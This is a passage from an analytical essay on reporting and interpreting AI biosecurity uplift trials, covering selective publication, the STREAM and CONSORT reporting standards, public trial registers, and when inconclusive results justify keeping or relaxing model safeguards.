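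A more serious worry is that publishing a positive count could help malicious people choose a model. If 45 of 60 novices succeeded with a particular model and 4 of 60 without it, anyone who read the results would know which model to use. A company could reasonably tighten its safeguards before publishing such a result, or give the numbers to a government first.

That argument does not justify withholding an inconclusive result, because 8 successes against 4 is weak advertising. If a company uses the argument only after worrying trials and publishes counts after reassuring ones, outsiders who know this can infer a worrying result when it publishes nothing. A company can avoid this by deciding before the trial what it will publish and when, whatever the outcome.

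The press may also misread the numbers. "AI doubles novices' success in the laboratory" accurately describes 8 against 4, but it would be a bad headline because the interval for the ratio starts well below 1. "AI gives novices no help" is just as unjustified, and the misleading summary makes it more likely. Putting the verdict and the interval in the first sentence reduces both risks.

Finally, fuller reporting should take little time, even when a release is days away. The accurate summary of the invented trial is under 100 words, and every number in it comes from the planning documents or the main analysis. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many of its criteria take only a few sentences.

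### What STREAM and CONSORT cover

Two published standards are relevant to such a report, but neither was designed for it. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, in which models answer questions without human participants. McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting these criteria is not sufficient for an uplift study. Their appendix gives preliminary guidance based on interviews with people who have run such studies. Luca Righetti, the corresponding author, was also a senior author of the 2025 trial.

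CONSORT is a standard for reporting randomized trials in medicine. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn against the "common error" of treating a non-significant result as proof that two treatments are equivalent. They recommend using the confidence interval to check whether the data are consistent with an effect large enough to matter.

| Subject | STREAM (ChemBio) | CONSORT 2025 |
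|---|---|---|
| Results | Summary statistics with a measure of uncertainty | Numbers analyzed and results for each arm, with absolute and relative effects and their precision |
| Sample size | What the study has enough power to show, and what it does not | Every assumption behind the calculation |
| Threshold for a conclusion | Scores that would rule a capability in or out, and when the developer set them | Whether the trial tests for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority |
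| AI models | Exact versions, active safeguards, tools, and participants' training | The intervention as planned and as participants actually received it |
| Changes | Whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons |
| Withheld details | A statement from an independent third party | The reasons for not sharing data |

CONSORT is much more precise than STREAM about results. A developer that followed CONSORT could not publish a P value without the counts and confidence interval. STREAM is better on matters specific to AI, such as whether the safeguards were on. Its appendix recommends reporting how the team chose the task and recruited participants, and what it did to stop the control group from using AI. But the appendix does not specifically recommend publishing the number of successes in each arm, which is the most useful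 information for other researchers.

Neither standard covers whether a replication supports the earlier trial, contradicts it or is inconclusive. STREAM comes closest, because it covers the results that would change the developer's conclusion about risk. A replication report also needs this verdict, because its readers want to know how the replication bears on the earlier trial.

A trial can satisfy either checklist and still be bad. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A developer could meet every criterion while reporting a trial with ten people per arm, though readers could then see that it was too small.

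There is some evidence that checklists improve reporting. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 16,000 medical trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items than journals that did not. The comparison does not prove that the checklist caused the difference, because careful journals may be more likely to endorse it.

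### What existing trials have disclosed

The study by Hong and colleagues, which they say satisfies CONSORT 2025, is the best available model for a public report. They give the counts, the planned success rates, the changes and the dates when participants received each new AI model. The preregistration, statistical analysis plan and analysis code are public, and the code comes with instructions for reproducing the analyses. The data availability statement links to the preregistration and the analysis plan but does not mention participants' individual data, which CONSORT also covers.

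The advisory board that authorized publication included one representative from each of two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say that funders had no authority over the design. Still, a similar board could block an unwelcome result in another trial, and outsiders might never know that the trial existed. Planners could reduce that risk by letting such a board decide only which hazardous details to remove, not whether to publish the counts.

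Reports on the small pilots described earlier gave much less detail, and Anthropic and the UK institute did not even give the size of each arm. McCaslin and colleagues raise a similar problem with a separate trial in Anthropic's Claude 4 model report, which tested whether AI helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. They think such tests can be valuable, but less so if outsiders cannot examine the methods.

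These omissions matter less for a pilot than for a replication. Few people would change their view of the 2025 trial because eight novices did well on basic protocols. A company that announces it repeated the 2025 trial and got the same result is making a much stronger claim, and needs to show the numbers.

### When only clear results come out

Publishing the details of each released trial does not correct the bias that arises when organizations choose which trials to release. Suppose ten companies each run a trial with 76 people per arm, and AI doubles the true success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. With Fisher's test, about three of the ten will find a significant uplift, and their average estimate will be about 12 percentage points instead of the true 6.6.

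If only those three results become public, the published record will exaggerate the uplift. If companies publish only the seven non-significant results, their average will be between 4 and 5 points, but readers will see only announcements of "no significant uplift".

Publishing only the clear results, in both directions, could also mislead outsiders. Of the ten trials, one or two would probably exclude a 10-point rise, with estimates near zero, and about three would find a significant rise. The other five or six would stay private, although their estimates would mostly lie in between and be closest to the truth. Outsiders would see a few trials that seem to contradict one another, and might attribute the disagreement to differences in models or laboratories when it came from chance and selective release.

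In medicine, sponsors tend to prefer evidence that a treatment works. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies in which industry-funded trials were 1.34 times as likely as other trials to reach favorable conclusions. In uplift trials, by contrast, "no uplift" is usually the convenient answer for an AI company, though sponsors who want attention for biosecurity risks might prefer a finding of uplift. Nobody can tell from the published results which pressure is stronger.

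A public register of trials begun would show how many results are missing. In medicine, an influential committee of journal editors has since 2004 considered a trial for publication only if its researchers registered it before enrolling the first participant. The World Health Organization wants the main results of medical trials to be public within 12 months of completion. The Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethics for medical research, obliges researchers to make inconclusive and negative findings public as well as positive ones.

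These rules cover medical trials, so they do not bind AI companies running uplift trials. A voluntary register could still list the sponsor's name, the start date, the planned number of people in each arm, a general description of the primary endpoint, the family of AI models and the expected end date. None of this would help anyone make a weapon. If a trial had posted no result a year after its planned end, readers would know that evidence was missing and roughly how much. A preregistration that stays private until its authors choose to release it does not serve this purpose, because readers cannot tell when a trial has gone unreported.

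Registers have weaknesses. In medicine, some researchers still fail to register trials, and many who do never post their results. Companies could also call an abandoned trial a "pilot" to keep it off the register. A reasonable rule would require registration of every study that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, whatever its size, because small pilots are the easiest to run repeatedly and report selectively.

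### Deciding with an inconclusive result

People responsible for safeguards cannot always wait for a better trial. An inconclusive result should change their estimate of the risk only a little, so their decision depends mostly on what they believed before and on the consequences of being wrong.

Whether the result changes a decision depends on how likely the reader already thought uplift was. Suppose AI either has no effect or doubles novices' success, and that if it doubles success, a safeguard would prevent harm ten times as large as the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is then worthwhile whenever the probability of doubling is above 10%. The invented trial would move a reader who starts at 50% to 68%, who would add the safeguard either way, but it would move a reader who starts at 8% to about 16%, which changes the decision.

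The same calculation shows how much evidence would justify removing a safeguard. Lowering the probability of an effect from 50% to 10% would take results nine times as probable if AI has no effect as if it has one. Even the 2025 results, at about 2.6 times, fall well short.

In his post for METR, Righetti recommends that policymakers look at all the evidence, not only trials, because a trial may underestimate what people can do with AI outside it. For example, outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. An inconclusive trial gives more reason to look at other evidence, such as whether the model's written advice on the difficult steps is correct.

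The decision-maker could then take one or more of these steps:

- Keep existing safeguards in place, and explain that the trial did not provide a reason to relax them.
- Enroll more people under a plan that accounts for the first analysis, or pool the result with other trials.
- Add a safeguard temporarily, with a date for review and a stated result that would end it.
- Delay a release that the company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, while continuing one that it can.

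Which of these is best depends largely on whether the company can reverse its decision later. An inconclusive result should be treated as weaker support for a release that the company cannot take back.

### Safeguards when nobody can rule the risk out

Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule the risk out. Under that approach, a company has to show that a model is safe enough, so an inconclusive trial leaves safeguards on. If a company instead acts only after a significant result, the same trial leaves them off.

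The best argument for the precautionary default is that it gives companies a reason to pay for more participants and a better task, because they have to keep safeguards until a trial excludes the uplift that matters. If they had to add safeguards only after a trial found a significant uplift, they could run a small, cheap trial and usually avoid the cost of safeguards. The invented trial, for example, had about a two-in-three chance of missing a real doubling.

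Righetti estimates that recent safety classifiers took teams of engineers months to develop, so he argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are necessary. Using them early also lets engineers find weaknesses and reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions that models refuse. These are strong reasons to build and test safeguards early, but weaker reasons to apply the strictest version to every user, because engineers can learn a good deal from a limited deployment.

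The main argument against keeping restrictions by default is that they may never be lifted. No affordable trial can rule out every uplift, however small. Ruling out even a 5-point rise would take hundreds of people per arm, or well over a thousand if AI helped slightly. If a company must keep restrictions until a trial rules out any effect, it will keep them permanently, and trials will lose much of their purpose.

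Restrictions also harm biologists, students and doctors outside the trial, who lose useful answers when a model refuses legitimate questions. This harm grows as models become better at science. A developer that treats every small, inconclusive pilot as a reason for new restrictions could impose them without real evidence of danger. It could also use a badly designed trial as an excuse for restrictions it wanted for other reasons.

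The company could answer much of this objection by committing, before the trial, to relax a particular safeguard if the upper end of the 90% interval falls below a margin of 10 points, and to keep it otherwise. If AI has no effect, a trial the size of the 2025 one would have about an 80% chance of meeting that condition. The company would also have to rerun the trial or find other evidence when it released a much stronger model.

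The margin is the hardest part to agree on, because it determines how much extra risk a company accepts in exchange for usefulness. With a 10-point margin, a company could remove the safeguard even if that raised novices' success rate from 6.6% to just over 16%. Someone worried about large numbers of attackers would want a much smaller margin, which would require a larger trial or longer restrictions. The company that sells the model should not set the margin alone.
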